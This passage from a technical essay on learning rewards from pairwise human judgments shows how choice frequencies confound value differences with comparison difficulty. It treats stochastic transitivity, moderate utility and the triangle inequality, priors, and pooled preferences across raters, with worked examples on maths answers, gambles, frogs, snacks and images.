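We can assume that people usually choose what they prefer, even if inconsistently, and allow only planners that add noise with a median of zero. This rules out the theorem's most alarming examples, but the problem of telling a weak preference from a hard comparison remains.

The table lists some explanations that fit all three choice frequencies, and the assumption that rules out each one. It gives the difficulties in the order A–B, A–C, B–C.

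| What the raters want | How they choose | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At fixed frequencies, regardless of value | People usually choose what they prefer |
| To make the choices they make | Perfectly | Value belongs to the answers, not to the act of choosing |
| To avoid the choices they make | By always failing | People usually choose what they prefer |
| A most, C least | By usually picking the worse answer | People usually choose what they prefer |
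| A = 0, B = 1, C = 4 | With difficulties of 0.5, 8 and 8 | Neither assumption |
| A = 0, B = 1, C = 1.01 | With difficulties of 0.5, 2.02 and 0.027 | Neither assumption |

Assuming that the raters are rational does not exclude the greedy explanation, because they are perfectly rational under that explanation. To exclude it, we also have to assume that an answer's value stays the same whether or not the rater picks it this time.

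The raters in the last two rows are noisy but unbiased. They want different things, which can change which improvement is worth more. Suppose a developer has a large set of plainly written answers with wrong proofs, and can either improve the layout of 100 of them or correct the proofs in 50. If the values are 0, 1 and 4, the layout is worth 100 units and the proofs 200. If they are 0, 1 and 1.01, the layout is still worth 100 but the proofs only 50.5. Someone who only had to pick the best answer could ignore this difference, because C is best under both sets of values.

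To learn more about the reward, we have to specify the planner more closely. If we specify it completely, behaviour can reveal almost everything about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that Boltzmann-rational behaviour in a known environment, with a known β, determines the reward function except for two kinds of adjustment. One adds bonuses that cancel out along the way as the agent reaches and leaves states. The other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its expected reward the same. But an observer of the raters does not know β, which may differ from pair to pair.

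Even now that the planners are all of one kind, preferring models with as few different difficulties as possible does not identify the true one. A single difficulty for all pairs cannot reproduce the three frequencies, so at least two are necessary. If A–C and B–C have the same difficulty, the frequencies imply that a correct proof is worth four times as much as a good layout, which is the true ratio. But if A–B and B–C have the same difficulty, the frequencies imply that a correct proof is worth only about 1.2 times as much. Both models have two difficulties and fit perfectly. The reason to prefer the true one is that comparing either A or B with C requires checking a proof. An analyst can learn this from reading the answers but not from counting the choices.

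### A prior over values and difficulties

A Bayesian analyst can express such knowledge as prior probabilities. To calculate how probable some behaviour is under a given reward function, she has to average over the possible planners, which requires a prior probability for each. For a single pair with noisy, unbiased raters, this means a prior for the pair's difficulty.

Let v be the value difference between C and A, and c the difficulty of comparing them. Suppose the analyst is sure that C is better but has only a vague idea of how large v and c are, so she gives ln v and ln c independent standard normal priors. Each quantity then has a median of 1 and a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 7.1.

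Unlimited judgments fix the ratio v/c at 0.5. To see what this does to her beliefs about v, write

S = ln v + ln c and D = ln v − ln c, so that ln v = (S + D)/2.

Under her prior, S and D are independent, each with variance 2. The judgments fix D at ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 and carry no information about S, so the variance of ln v falls from 1 to ½ and its mean moves from 0 to −0.35. The value difference v then has a posterior median of 0.71 and a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 2.8.

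The interval never gets narrower than this. A thousand judgments, with raters choosing C 62% of the time, already bring it almost exactly to this width. The half of her original uncertainty that comes from S remains, because the value difference and the difficulty could both be small or both be large.

In the example, the true value difference is 4, which is outside the interval. The analyst would give a probability of less than 1% to a difference that large. Her calculation is correct, but her prior centred the difficulty on 1 when the true figure is 8, and she cannot learn this from the judgments. With an equally vague prior centred on 8, the same data would have given a median of 2 and an interval from 0.5 to 8. The judgments are about 1.4 times as probable under her original prior, so they slightly favour the prior that is further from the truth.

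A prior helps when it contains information about the difficulty. Suppose the analyst has evidence from another source that comparisons involving a proof have a difficulty of about 8, and she is 95% sure that it lies between 4.9 and 13. The median for the value difference is then 3.7, with an interval from 2.3 to 5.9. Her information about the difficulty also informs her estimate of the value difference because the judgments link the two.

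Even a vague prior leaves the analyst less sure of a wrong answer than she would be if she assumed that all comparisons are equally hard. If she applies her original prior separately to B against A, where the ratio is 2, she gets a median of 1.4 for the value of a good layout. From these two pairs alone, she would still wrongly think that a correct proof is probably worth less than a good layout, but she would give a probability of about 24% that it is worth more. With equal difficulties, she would have been certain that it is worth less.

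### Estimating values and noise together

Recent research on inferring rewards and rationality jointly runs into the same limit. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyses two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players choose by the logit rule with the same unknown amount of noise. Their behaviour again determines only the ratio of payoffs to noise, so a careful player in a game for small stakes looks the same as an erratic one in a game for large stakes.

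To separate the two, Virk and colleagues assume they know the overall size of the payoff weights. They prove that the observed play then determines both the weights and the noise, provided that the players do not choose uniformly at random and the features of the game vary enough to tell the weights apart. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated noise is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are still correct. In a simulation with 20 actions for each player, they tried sizes from a tenth of the true one to ten times it, and the error in the relative weights stayed low. The method works because the same noise applies to every choice. In the maths example, the difficulty varies by a factor of 16 between pairs, so fixing the unit of value does not recover the relative worth of layout and proofs.

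The problem also affects learning from human feedback. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a human labeller's β is not identifiable, and so cannot be estimated, without a calibration reward function. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β depend on the particular responses being compared, rather than using a single value for each person or type of feedback. This is closer to how difficulty works in the example, but it adds many more unknowns.

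Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines what comparisons can reveal when the noise can differ from one comparison to the next. In his model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer is

η + β × (value difference),

where β measures how much attention the rater gives to this comparison and η is a default tendency, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. His β is the inverse of the comparison difficulty. He distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where the difference is large but costly to notice. He proves that comparison data alone do not identify the values, the attention and the defaults separately. If the default can be anything, the data no longer show even which answer is better.

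Xing argues that neither more data nor a prior solves this problem. The calculation for C against A supports his claim about data, but his claim about priors needs a qualification. A prior based on separate evidence about difficulty does narrow the range of values, although that evidence can't come from the comparisons.

Some researchers therefore supply the missing information themselves. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from initial demonstrations, then asks for more that focus on features people may have neglected. The researchers assume that the person's values are the same in both sets. For the new demonstrations, they set the rationality parameter high for the features the robot asked about and low for the others. This choice of settings is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is plausible because the person has just been told to attend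 to those features, but the demonstrations do not establish it.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) changes the data instead. It proves that if a bias distorts a user's choices in a fixed way, an observer can never distinguish her from an unbiased user by her actions alone. But the distortion from confirmation bias depends on what she already believes, and a block of trials with zero reward makes that bias identifiable. The observer knows the reward in those trials because he set it himself.

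## Many pairs: what violations of stochastic transitivity reveal

Each answer in the maths example appears in two comparisons and is worth the same in both. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C's lead over A must be larger than both C's lead over B and B's lead over A. This is true however hard the comparisons are, so the three choice frequencies together contain information that none of them contains alone.

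Choice frequencies from many pairs still don't determine both the options' values and the difficulty of each comparison. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair supplies one frequency but adds one unknown, its difficulty. The analyst must also find n − 1 value differences, one of which can serve as the unit. Even if she knows the link function, she has n − 2 more unknowns than frequencies. With three options, if A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, the value of C is still undetermined.

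### Three versions of transitivity

Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. *Stochastic transitivity* extends this idea to choice frequencies. It has three versions, which all start from the premise that she chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time. They differ in how often she must then choose x over z:

- Weak: at least half the time.
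- Moderate: more often than the smaller of the first two frequencies, unless all three are equal.
- Strong: at least as often as the larger of the first two, and strictly more often if both are above one half.

For example, if she chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, the weak version requires her to choose x over z at least 50% of the time, the moderate version more than 60%, and the strong version more than 80%.

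Each version is equivalent to a model of choice. *Weak utility* is the general ratio formula, in which each pair can have any positive difficulty. *Moderate utility*, the model that Halff proposed, is the same formula with one restriction. Difficulty must obey the *triangle inequality*, as distances do:

c(x,z) ≤ c(x,y) + c(y,z).

Under *simple scalability*, how often x is chosen over y depends only on the two values, rising with u(x) and falling with u(y). The model has no separate parameter for each pair. Boltzmann choice is a special case.

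Simple scalability implies the strong version. Suppose u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z). Because u(x) ≥ u(y), x is chosen over z at least as often as y is, so ρ(x,z) ≥ ρ(y,z). Because u(y) ≥ u(z), x is chosen over z at least as often as it is chosen over y, so ρ(x,z) ≥ ρ(x,y). Tversky and Russo proved the converse.

The table applies the conditions to the maths example, where raters choose B over A 88% of the time and C over B 59% of the time.

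| Model | Comparison difficulty | Required frequency of C over A |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | Any positive number for each pair | At least 50% |
| Moderate utility | Obeys the triangle inequality | More than 59% |
| Simple scalability | No separate number for each pair | More than 88% |
| Boltzmann choice | The same for every pair | 91% |

The last row follows from Duncan Luce's rule that the odds of choosing C over A must equal the odds of choosing C over B times the odds of choosing B over A. Raters actually choose C over A 62% of the time. This satisfies the weak and moderate conditions but falls 26 percentage points short of the strong one. A hundred judgments of each pair would usually be enough to detect a shortfall that large.

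Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) note in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that strong transitivity is logically equivalent to a principle called independence from irrelevant alternatives. For choices between two options, this principle means that if x does better than y against one option, x also does better than y against any other. The raters violate it, because B does better than C against A but loses to C directly.

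### What the triangle inequality adds

The triangle inequality limits how hard a comparison can be. If x is easy to compare with y, and y with z, then x and z can't be very hard to compare. Halff showed that this restricts choice frequencies. To see how, suppose u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z), write r for the ratio of value difference to difficulty, and let m be the smaller of r(x,y) and r(y,z). Then

u(x) − u(z) = r(x,y) c(x,y) + r(y,z) c(y,z)
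≥ m [c(x,y) + c(y,z)]
≥ m c(x,z).

The first line splits the value difference into two steps, the second replaces both ratios by the smaller one, and the third applies the triangle inequality. Dividing by c(x,z) gives r(x,z) ≥ m. Since F is increasing, ρ(x,z) is at least the smaller of the other two frequencies.

This is almost the moderate condition, which also specifies when the inequality is strict. Both difficulties are positive, so if r(x,y) and r(y,z) differ, the second line is strictly smaller than the first, and ρ(x,z) exceeds the smaller frequency. If r(x,y) and r(y,z) are equal, ρ(x,z) is either above both frequencies or equal to both.

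Suppose someone chooses x over y 95% of the time and y over z 95% of the time, but x over z only 51% of the time. Weak utility allows this, but by the argument above, x and z must then be harder to compare than the other two pairs combined, so difficulty doesn't behave like a distance. Moderate utility predicts at least 95% for x over z.

He and Natenzon proved the converse in Theorem 1 of *Moderate Utility*. If choice frequencies on a finite set of options satisfy moderate transitivity, then some combination of values, a link function, and difficulties that obey the triangle inequality reproduces them exactly. Moderate utility therefore implies nothing about choices between two options beyond moderate transitivity. They also proved that weak transitivity is equivalent to weak utility, so the triangle inequality accounts for the entire difference between moderate and weak transitivity.

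With three options, weak transitivity allows all six ways of ranking the three frequencies by size, moderate transitivity allows four, and strong transitivity allows two. The moderate condition becomes much more restrictive as options are added. He and Natenzon calculate that with four options it allows less than a quarter of the rankings that weak transitivity allows, and with five options less than a seventeenth.

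### What the frequencies settle

By Theorem 1, a suitable u, c and F exist, but He and Natenzon remark that choices over a finite set of options can't determine them uniquely. In their proof, they use this freedom to set each option's value equal to its rank, and then build difficulties and a link function around these values.

In the maths example, the proof gives A, B and C the values 1, 2 and 3. The difficulties are 8 for A–B, 18 for A–C and 10 for B–C, which obey the triangle inequality. The ratios of value difference to difficulty are 1/8, 1/9 and 1/10, and the link function only has to equal 88%, 62% and 59% at those points. The assigned values make C's lead over A twice B's lead over A, but in the example it is four times as large.

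Some conclusions hold for every u, c and F that fit. He and Natenzon's Proposition 2 lists two:

1. ρ(x,y) ≥ ½ exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so the frequencies determine the order of the values.
2. If ρ(x,y) > ρ(x,z) > ρ(y,z) ≥ ½, then c(x,y) < c(x,z), so some violations of strong transitivity determine which of two comparisons is harder.

The second follows from the order of the values. Since y is at least as good as z, x leads z by at least as much as it leads y. If she chooses x less often against z than against y, the comparison with z must be harder. This argument doesn't need the triangle inequality, so it works for weak utility too.

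The maths example is the mirror image, because the two pairs share the worst option instead of the best. C leads A by more than B does, yet raters choose C over A less often than they choose B over A. A–C must therefore be harder to compare than A–B. With a logistic link function we can say more. The ratio for A–C is a quarter of the ratio for A–B, and the value difference is larger, so A–C is more than four times as hard as A–B. (It is actually sixteen times as hard.)

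B–C is more elusive. Si works out exactly which rankings of difficulty can produce a given set of frequencies for three options. The rule depends on the pair with the largest value difference, which here is A–C:

- If this pair is the hardest of the three, any frequencies that respect the order of the values are possible.
- If it is second hardest, people must choose the better option more often in it than in the hardest pair.
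- If it is the easiest, it must have the highest frequency of all.

A–C has a frequency of 62%, so it can't be the easiest pair. It can be the second hardest only if B–C, at 59%, is the hardest. That leaves three of the six possible difficulty rankings. A–C is harder than A–B in all three, but B–C can be the hardest pair, the easiest or the one in between.

Without further assumptions, these choices can establish only the order of the values and a partial order of the difficulties. In applied work, analysts learn more by restricting the form of the model or by using options with measured attributes. In a separate paper, He and Natenzon (2023) describe each option by a list of numbers, adapt postulates from a theory of choice between lotteries, and add three postulates about choices between two options. Under these postulates, the choice data uniquely determine how much options differ in quality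 and how much they differ in kind.

### Testing with a small improvement

The story of the bicycle and the pony also suggests an experiment in which we find two options that a person chooses equally often, make one slightly better, and offer her the choice again. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen described the idea in 1958, using bundles of goods that involve many trade-offs.

If the child always chooses the better bicycle over the old one, strong transitivity requires her to always choose it over the pony too, even though a bell doesn't settle all the trade-offs between a bicycle and a pony. Moderate transitivity requires only that she choose it over the pony more than half the time. If she still hesitates between the better bicycle and the pony, they must be harder to compare than the two bicycles.

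The test can also measure how much harder one comparison is than the other. Let δ be the value of the improvement. The old bicycle and the pony are worth the same to her, so the better bicycle is worth δ more than either. The ratio behind her choices is δ/c₁ against the old bicycle and δ/c₂ against the pony. Dividing the first by the second cancels δ and leaves c₂/c₁. When two options tie in value, an analyst who knows the link function can therefore calculate relative difficulty without knowing δ.

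Tversky and Russo's rectangles fit this pattern. The inmates split 50–50 between the two smaller rectangles, but picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape and 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. Strong transitivity would have required the second figure to be at least 85%. The logistic ratios are 1.73 and 0.71, so the larger rectangle was about 2.4 times as hard to compare with the differently shaped one as with the similar one. A normal link function also gives about 2.4.

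A second example comes from choices between gambles. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, analysed the choices of 21 male Caltech students. One gamble paid about $20 with a probability of 0.7. The other paid out with a probability of 0.3, and the researchers used 160 earlier choices to estimate the prize that would make each student indifferent between the two. They then added third gambles that resembled one of these two.

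He and Natenzon report that when a third gamble had a larger prize and a higher probability of winning than the safer gamble, students chose it over the safer gamble 95% of the time, but over the riskier gamble 78% of the time. When the third gamble was worse than the safer one on both counts, students chose the safer gamble over it 96% of the time and the riskier gamble over it 67% of the time. Both results violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity.

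Soltani and colleagues report that most students did not choose the two tailored gambles equally often in the main experiment, so these students were not perfectly indifferent. For a single student, using both an improved and a worsened gamble guards against this problem. If he preferred the riskier gamble, he should have chosen it over the worsened gamble more reliably than he chose the safer gamble over the worsened one. If he preferred the safer gamble, he should have chosen the improved gamble more reliably over the riskier one than over the safer one. In either case, one of the two results contradicts the prediction. But the published frequencies pool all the students, and a mix of people with different tastes could produce both results.

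Another weakness is how the experiment presented the gambles. Students looked at three gambles for eight seconds, then one disappeared and they had two seconds to choose between the others. In other trials the third gamble stayed on the screen, but only to disguise the purpose of the experiment, and Soltani and colleagues excluded these trials from their own analysis. Their main finding was that a third gamble affects the choice between the other two even after it disappears. The choice frequencies that He and Natenzon use may therefore differ from those the experiment would have produced if students had seen only two gambles.

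The same pattern appears in animals. He and Natenzon cite an experiment in which female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls. The females chose call B over call A 63% of the time and A over C 84% of the time, but B over C only 69% of the time. Strong transitivity would require them to choose B over C more than 84% of the time. A and C must therefore be easier to compare than B and C. A and C were also closer together in call speed and attractiveness, the two features the experimenters measured. In the gambles, too, the easier pairs had more similar prizes and probabilities. This suggests that we might be able to calculate difficulty from the features of the options.

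He and Natenzon also quote a 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that people frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy the weak and moderate versions, with a few exceptions.

The maths example contains its own small-improvement test, because B is A with a better layout. Raters notice the improvement easily and choose B over A 88% of the time. But they choose A over C 38% of the time and B over C 41% of the time, so the improvement hardly helps against C.

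### Bounds on the value of C

This small shift, from 38% to 41%, also lets us estimate C's value. Improving the layout adds one unit of value and reduces the ratio behind C's lead from 0.5 to 0.375. If C is exactly as hard to compare with B as with A, each unit of value accounts for 0.125 of the ratio, so C leads A by 0.5/0.125 = 4 units, which is the true figure.

An analyst unwilling to assume that the two comparisons are exactly equal in difficulty can instead assume the triangle inequality, which is weaker and implies that they are nearly equal. Under the triangle inequality, two options that are easy to compare with each other must be about equally hard to compare with any third option.

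To turn this into bounds, set u(A) = 0, u(B) = 1 and u(C) = v. With a logistic link function the three ratios are 2, 0.5 and 0.375. Dividing each value difference by its ratio gives

c(A,B) = 0.5,
c(A,C) = 2v,
c(B,C) = 8(v − 1)/3.

Without the triangle inequality, any v above 1 makes all three difficulties positive and fits the data perfectly. With it, A–C can be no harder than A–B and B–C together:

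2v ≤ 0.5 + 8(v − 1)/3.

Multiplying by 6 gives 12v ≤ 3 + 16v − 16, so v ≥ 3.25. Similarly, B–C can be no harder than A–B and A–C together:

8(v − 1)/3 ≤ 0.5 + 2v.

This becomes 16v − 16 ≤ 3 + 12v, so v ≤ 4.75. The remaining triangle inequality, with A–B on the left, holds for every v above 1, so the value of C must lie between 3.25 and 4.75.

| Value of C | A–B difficulty | A–C difficulty | B–C difficulty | Triangle inequality |
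|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5 | 2.02 | 0.027 | Fails: A–C is too hard |
| 3.25 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | Holds, with nothing to spare |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | Holds |
| 4.75 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | Holds, with nothing to spare |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 24 | Fails: B–C is too hard |

The first row is the rival explanation from earlier sections. Under it, A and B would be easy to compare, B and C even easier, and A and C several times as hard as either, which the triangle inequality rules out.

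The range is wide, but it can be enough to make a decision. The developer who can either improve the layout of 100 answers or correct the proofs in 50 would gain 100 units from the layouts and between 162.5 and 237.5 from the proofs, so she should correct the proofs wherever v lies in the range. The analyst can also say that raters lose between ten and fifteen times as much value per choice from mistakes between A and C as from mistakes between A and B.

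The range would be narrower if the improvement in layout were easier to recognise. If raters chose B over A 98% of the time, with everything else unchanged, the difficulty of A–B would be 0.25 and v would lie between about 3.6 and 4.4. In a small-improvement test, it therefore helps to choose an improvement that people notice at once.

### How far to trust the bounds

The bounds depend heavily on the difference between two similar frequencies, 62% for C over A and 59% for C over B. If the analyst measured the second as 60%, she would put v between 4.2 and 6.4, and if she measured it as 58%, between 2.4 and 3.3. Neither range includes the true value of 4. With 1,000 judgments of the pair, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so errors of one point would be common. She would need about 2,100 judgments of each pair for the gap between 62% and 59% to equal two standard errors. If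 the two frequencies were the same, moderate transitivity would fail and no value of C would fit.

The shape of the link function matters less, as long as it is ordinary. With a normal link function, v is between 3.2 and 4.8. With a straight line, which Tversky used in a model of choice called elimination by aspects, v is between 3.1 and 5.1.

If the link function can have any shape, however, the bounds disappear and only the order of the values remains. The three ratios can then be any positive numbers in the same order as the frequencies. Moving the ratio for 62% close to the ratio for 59% raises both bounds without limit, and moving it close to the ratio for 88% brings the lower bound down towards 1. The values from He and Natenzon's proof, for example, put C at 2 with A set to 0 and B to 1. That requires a peculiar link function, in which the frequency rises from 50% to 62% as the ratio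 goes from 0 to 0.111, then jumps to 88% by 0.125. An analyst willing to rule out such jumps can keep something close to the original bounds.

Choices can count against the triangle inequality, but they can't confirm it. The three frequencies satisfy moderate transitivity, which shows only that *some* difficulties that obey the inequality would fit. Other difficulties, such as those in the first row of the table, fit equally well but break the inequality, and they might be the true ones.

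There is a good argument for treating difficulty as a distance when errors come from people's impressions of each option, as in Thurstone's model, and these impressions can be correlated. A rater who misjudges the proof in A will probably misjudge the same proof in B, so the error cancels when she compares A with B, but not when she compares either with C. He and Natenzon point out that the standard deviations that measure difficulty in this model always behave like distances.

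The triangle inequality is less convincing when one option is better than another in every respect. Suppose the child is also offered a rusty scooter that is worse than both the bicycle and the pony in every respect. Comparing it with either one involves no trade-offs, so the difficulty of both comparisons might be very low. The inequality would then imply that the bicycle and the pony are easy to compare with each other, which they are not.

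The developer's decision can stay the same even if the inequality fails somewhat. The inequality requires the difficulties of A–C and B–C to differ by no more than 0.5. But correcting the proofs remains the better choice as long as v is above 2, and at v = 2 the two difficulties would be 4 and 2.67, a difference of 1.33. So the analyst only has to believe that a change of layout alters the difficulty of comparing an answer with C by less than 1.33.

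### When there is no violation

If the frequencies come from a single set of values, a violation of strong transitivity shows that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Difficulties can also differ without causing a violation. For example, C's lead over A is four times B's lead over A, so strong transitivity can fail between these two pairs only if A–C is more than four times as hard as A–B.

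Suppose comparisons with C had a difficulty of 1.5 instead of 8, which is still three times the difficulty of comparing A with B. Raters would choose B over A 88% of the time, C over B 88% of the time and C over A 94% of the time. These frequencies satisfy strong transitivity. An analyst who took this as evidence that all three comparisons were equally difficult would infer equal value differences from the two 88% frequencies and place B halfway between A and C. She would conclude that a correct proof is worth twice as much as a good layout, when it is actually worth four times as much.

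Difficulties can be unequal even when the data fit Boltzmann choice perfectly. Suppose the frequencies were 88% for B over A, 73% for C over B and 95% for C over A. The logistic ratios are 2, 1 and 3, which add up as Boltzmann choice requires. With a common difficulty of 0.5, C is worth 1.5. But if C is worth 2.25, difficulties of 0.5 for A–B, 0.75 for A–C and 1.25 for B–C produce the same frequencies with the same link function, and they obey the triangle inequality. Repeating the earlier calculation shows that any value of C from 1.125 to 2.25 would fit. A researcher who picks 1.5 because a single difficulty is simpler is making an assumption, as she would be with any other value in this range.

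If the link function is unknown, adding more options that fit Boltzmann choice does not settle the matter either. Give each option the weight w = e^(βu), where u is its value under Boltzmann choice. The choice frequency is then

ρ(x,y) = w(x) / [w(x) + w(y)] = ½ + ½ × [w(x) − w(y)] / [w(x) + w(y)].

The right-hand side is the ratio formula with a linear link function. The weights are now the values, and the difficulty of each pair is the sum of its two weights. These sums obey the triangle inequality, so any set of choices that fits Boltzmann choice also fits a model in which better options are harder to compare.

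The two models differ on how much better one option is than another. For the frequencies of 88%, 73% and 95%, one model gives A, B and C weights of 1, 7.4 and 20.1, so C's lead over A is about three times B's. In the other model, it is one and a half times B's. Both models would fit the raters' choices equally well, however many more answers the raters compared.

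## Disagreement between people can look like difficulty

The last section's conclusions about difficulty assume that all the choice frequencies come from a single set of values. But most choice data come from many people who answer each question once, and people want different things. When an analyst pools their answers, a frequency of 62% may reflect differences in what people prefer, called *preference heterogeneity*, instead of inconsistency within each person. *Time will tell* notes that economists use random-utility models for both cases.

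In the maths example, suppose every rater has a fixed ranking of the three answers and never makes a mistake. The table shows how many percentage points each group of raters adds to each choice frequency.

| Ranking, best first | Share of raters | B over A | C over A | C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 47% | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| C, A, B | 12% | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 3% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 38% | 38 | 0 | 0 |
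| Total | 100% | 88 | 62 | 59 |

The totals exactly match the example's original frequencies, although nobody finds any comparison hard. C no longer has a single value, so the bounds of 3.25 and 4.75 don't describe anything. Under the original explanation, each rater who picks A over C loses 4 units of value, but here they lose nothing. If a developer could show everyone only one answer, C would be the best choice for all raters under the original explanation, but here 41% would prefer B.

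The frequencies don't determine the mix of rankings either. A population in which 59% of raters rank the options C-B-A, 26% B-A-C, 3% B-C-A and 12% A-B-C produces the same totals. So does a population in which half the raters have fixed rankings and the other half share the values 0, 1 and 4 but struggle to check proofs.

### Averages of individual choice rules

Si developed a way to work out which pooled frequencies different tastes can explain. She calls frequencies *collectively rationalizable* by a model if they are a weighted average of individual choice rules that each fit the model:

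ρ(x,y) = λ₁ρ₁(x,y) + λ₂ρ₂(x,y) + … + λ_N ρ_N(x,y).

Here ρ₁ to ρ_N are the choice frequencies of N types of people, and the λ's are their shares of the population. The shares must be the same for every pair. The types can have any preferences, and each type's choices can be noisy.

A geometric test avoids having to try every possible population. With three options, the frequencies ρ(x,y), ρ(y,z) and ρ(x,z) are the coordinates of a point in a cube. The points that one person can produce under simple scalability, where no pair has its own difficulty, form six regions, one for each ranking. Mixing two people gives a point on the straight line between their points, so mixtures of any number of people fill the *convex hull* of the regions, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all six. Different tastes can explain the pooled frequencies exactly when the point for those frequencies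 lies inside this shape, which a computer can check by solving a set of linear inequalities.

For three options, the condition is short:

1 ≤ ρ(x,y) + ρ(y,z) + ρ(z,x) ≤ 2.

The statements "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x" run in a circle, so anyone who ranks the three options agrees with one or two of them. If nobody makes mistakes, the sum is the average number of statements that people agree with. In the maths example, going from C to B to A and back to C gives 0.59 + 0.88 + 0.38 = 1.85.

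A person whose choices are noisy obeys the same limits if she satisfies strong transitivity. Suppose she ranks x above y above z. She then chooses x over z at least as often as x over y, so ρ(x,y) + ρ(z,x) is at most 1. Since ρ(y,z) is also at most 1, the sum of all three is at most 2. That sum is at least 1 because ρ(x,y) and ρ(y,z) are each at least one half.

The argument for the upper limit also works if ρ(x,z) is at least as large as just one of the other two frequencies, which is what moderate transitivity requires. Therefore, if a model with distance-like difficulties can explain three pooled frequencies, a population whose members never err can too. Si's computations show that this remains true for up to five options, so in these cases pooled choices cannot prove that such difficulties exist.

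With seven or more options, some choice patterns show that individuals must be noisy. In Si's example, people choose almost evenly between options that are one or two places apart in the ranking, but nearly always choose the better one when the options are further apart. A single noisy person can easily behave like this. Without noise, each person would follow a fixed ranking, and no mix of fixed rankings can split the population almost evenly on all the close pairs while nearly everyone agrees on the distant ones.

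### Patterns that separate the explanations

Some sets of three frequencies fit only one of the two explanations, and others fit both or neither.

| x over y | y over z | x over z | Sum around the circle | Hard comparisons alone | Different tastes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.85 | Fits | Fits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | Fits | Does not fit |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | Does not fit | Fits |
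| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 2.2 | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The first row is the maths example, with C, B and A as x, y and z. The other three come from Si.

In the second row, if 90% of people prefer x to y and 90% prefer y to z, at least 80% must hold both preferences and therefore prefer x to z, but the frequency is only 60%. One person could produce that frequency if x and z were very hard to compare, but the difficulties of the three comparisons would have to violate the triangle inequality, because 60% is below both of the other frequencies.

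The third row is the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Three equal groups rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two thirds of people then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No single set of values could produce this cycle, however hard the comparisons are, as long as people usually choose what they prefer.

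Only a combination of the two explanations fits the last row. Half the population could have frequencies of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other half 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The two halves would rank the options differently, and both would find some pairs harder than others.

Si also asks whether pooled choices can show which pair is hardest, assuming that people agree on this even if their tastes differ. In the second row, they show that it is x and z. But her conditions require the sum around the circle to be at least 2 or at most 1. So when different tastes alone can explain the frequencies, the hardest pair remains unknown unless the sum is exactly 1 or 2. In the maths example, it could be any of the three pairs. The earlier conclusion that A and C are harder to compare than A and B holds only if all raters share the same values.

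### Snacks and distorted images

Si applied her method to an experiment by John Clithero, in which 31 people each chose once between every pair of 17 snacks, 136 pairs in all. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If everyone shared one set of values and all pairs were equally hard to compare, the last figure would be above 84%.

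But people who never err could produce the same figures if 58% of them ranked the snacks KitKat > M&M's > Fruit Snacks, 23% ranked them Fruit Snacks > KitKat > M&M's, 16% ranked them Fruit Snacks > M&M's > KitKat, and 3% ranked them KitKat > Fruit Snacks > M&M's. Roughly, some people prefer chocolate, others prefer fruit, and most people in both groups prefer KitKat to M&M's.

Another three snacks formed a circle. People chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks over Reese's, and Reese's over M&M's, each 58% of the time. Condorcet's three groups would produce this if everyone chose their preferred snack 74% of the time. Si gives 87%, but that figure leaves out the times when people pick the snack they like less. The circle may also be due to chance, since 58% is only 18 people out of 31.

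Her other data set comes from Ekta Prashnani and colleagues, who asked people which of two distorted images looked more like an original. They used 40 originals and collected 40 answers to each of 4,800 questions. They then fitted a logistic model to score each image, much as a developer would fit a reward model. "Taste" here means how similar two images look to a particular person.

The table shows how often each model fits the frequencies for sets of five options. The column for random data gives the share of all possible frequencies that each model can fit, which measures how permissive the model is.

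| Model | Random data | Snacks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes, no differences in difficulty | 0.002% | 1% | 7% |
| Same tastes, distance-like difficulty | 0.5% | 42% | 75% |
| Same tastes, any difficulty | 12% | 74% | 93% |
| Different tastes, no differences in difficulty | 5% | 100% | 99% |

Si concludes that different tastes explain the data better than difficulty does, because different tastes fit more of the real data and less of the random data. This is true when difficulty can take any form, but distance-like difficulty is much less permissive than different tastes. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed weighing fit against permissiveness by subtracting the share of random data that an explanation fits from the share of real data it fits. For sets of five, different tastes score about 95 points in both experiments, against 42 and 75 for distance-like difficulty. For sets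 of three, distance-like difficulty scores higher, with 39 points against 33 for the snacks and 47 against 33 for the images.

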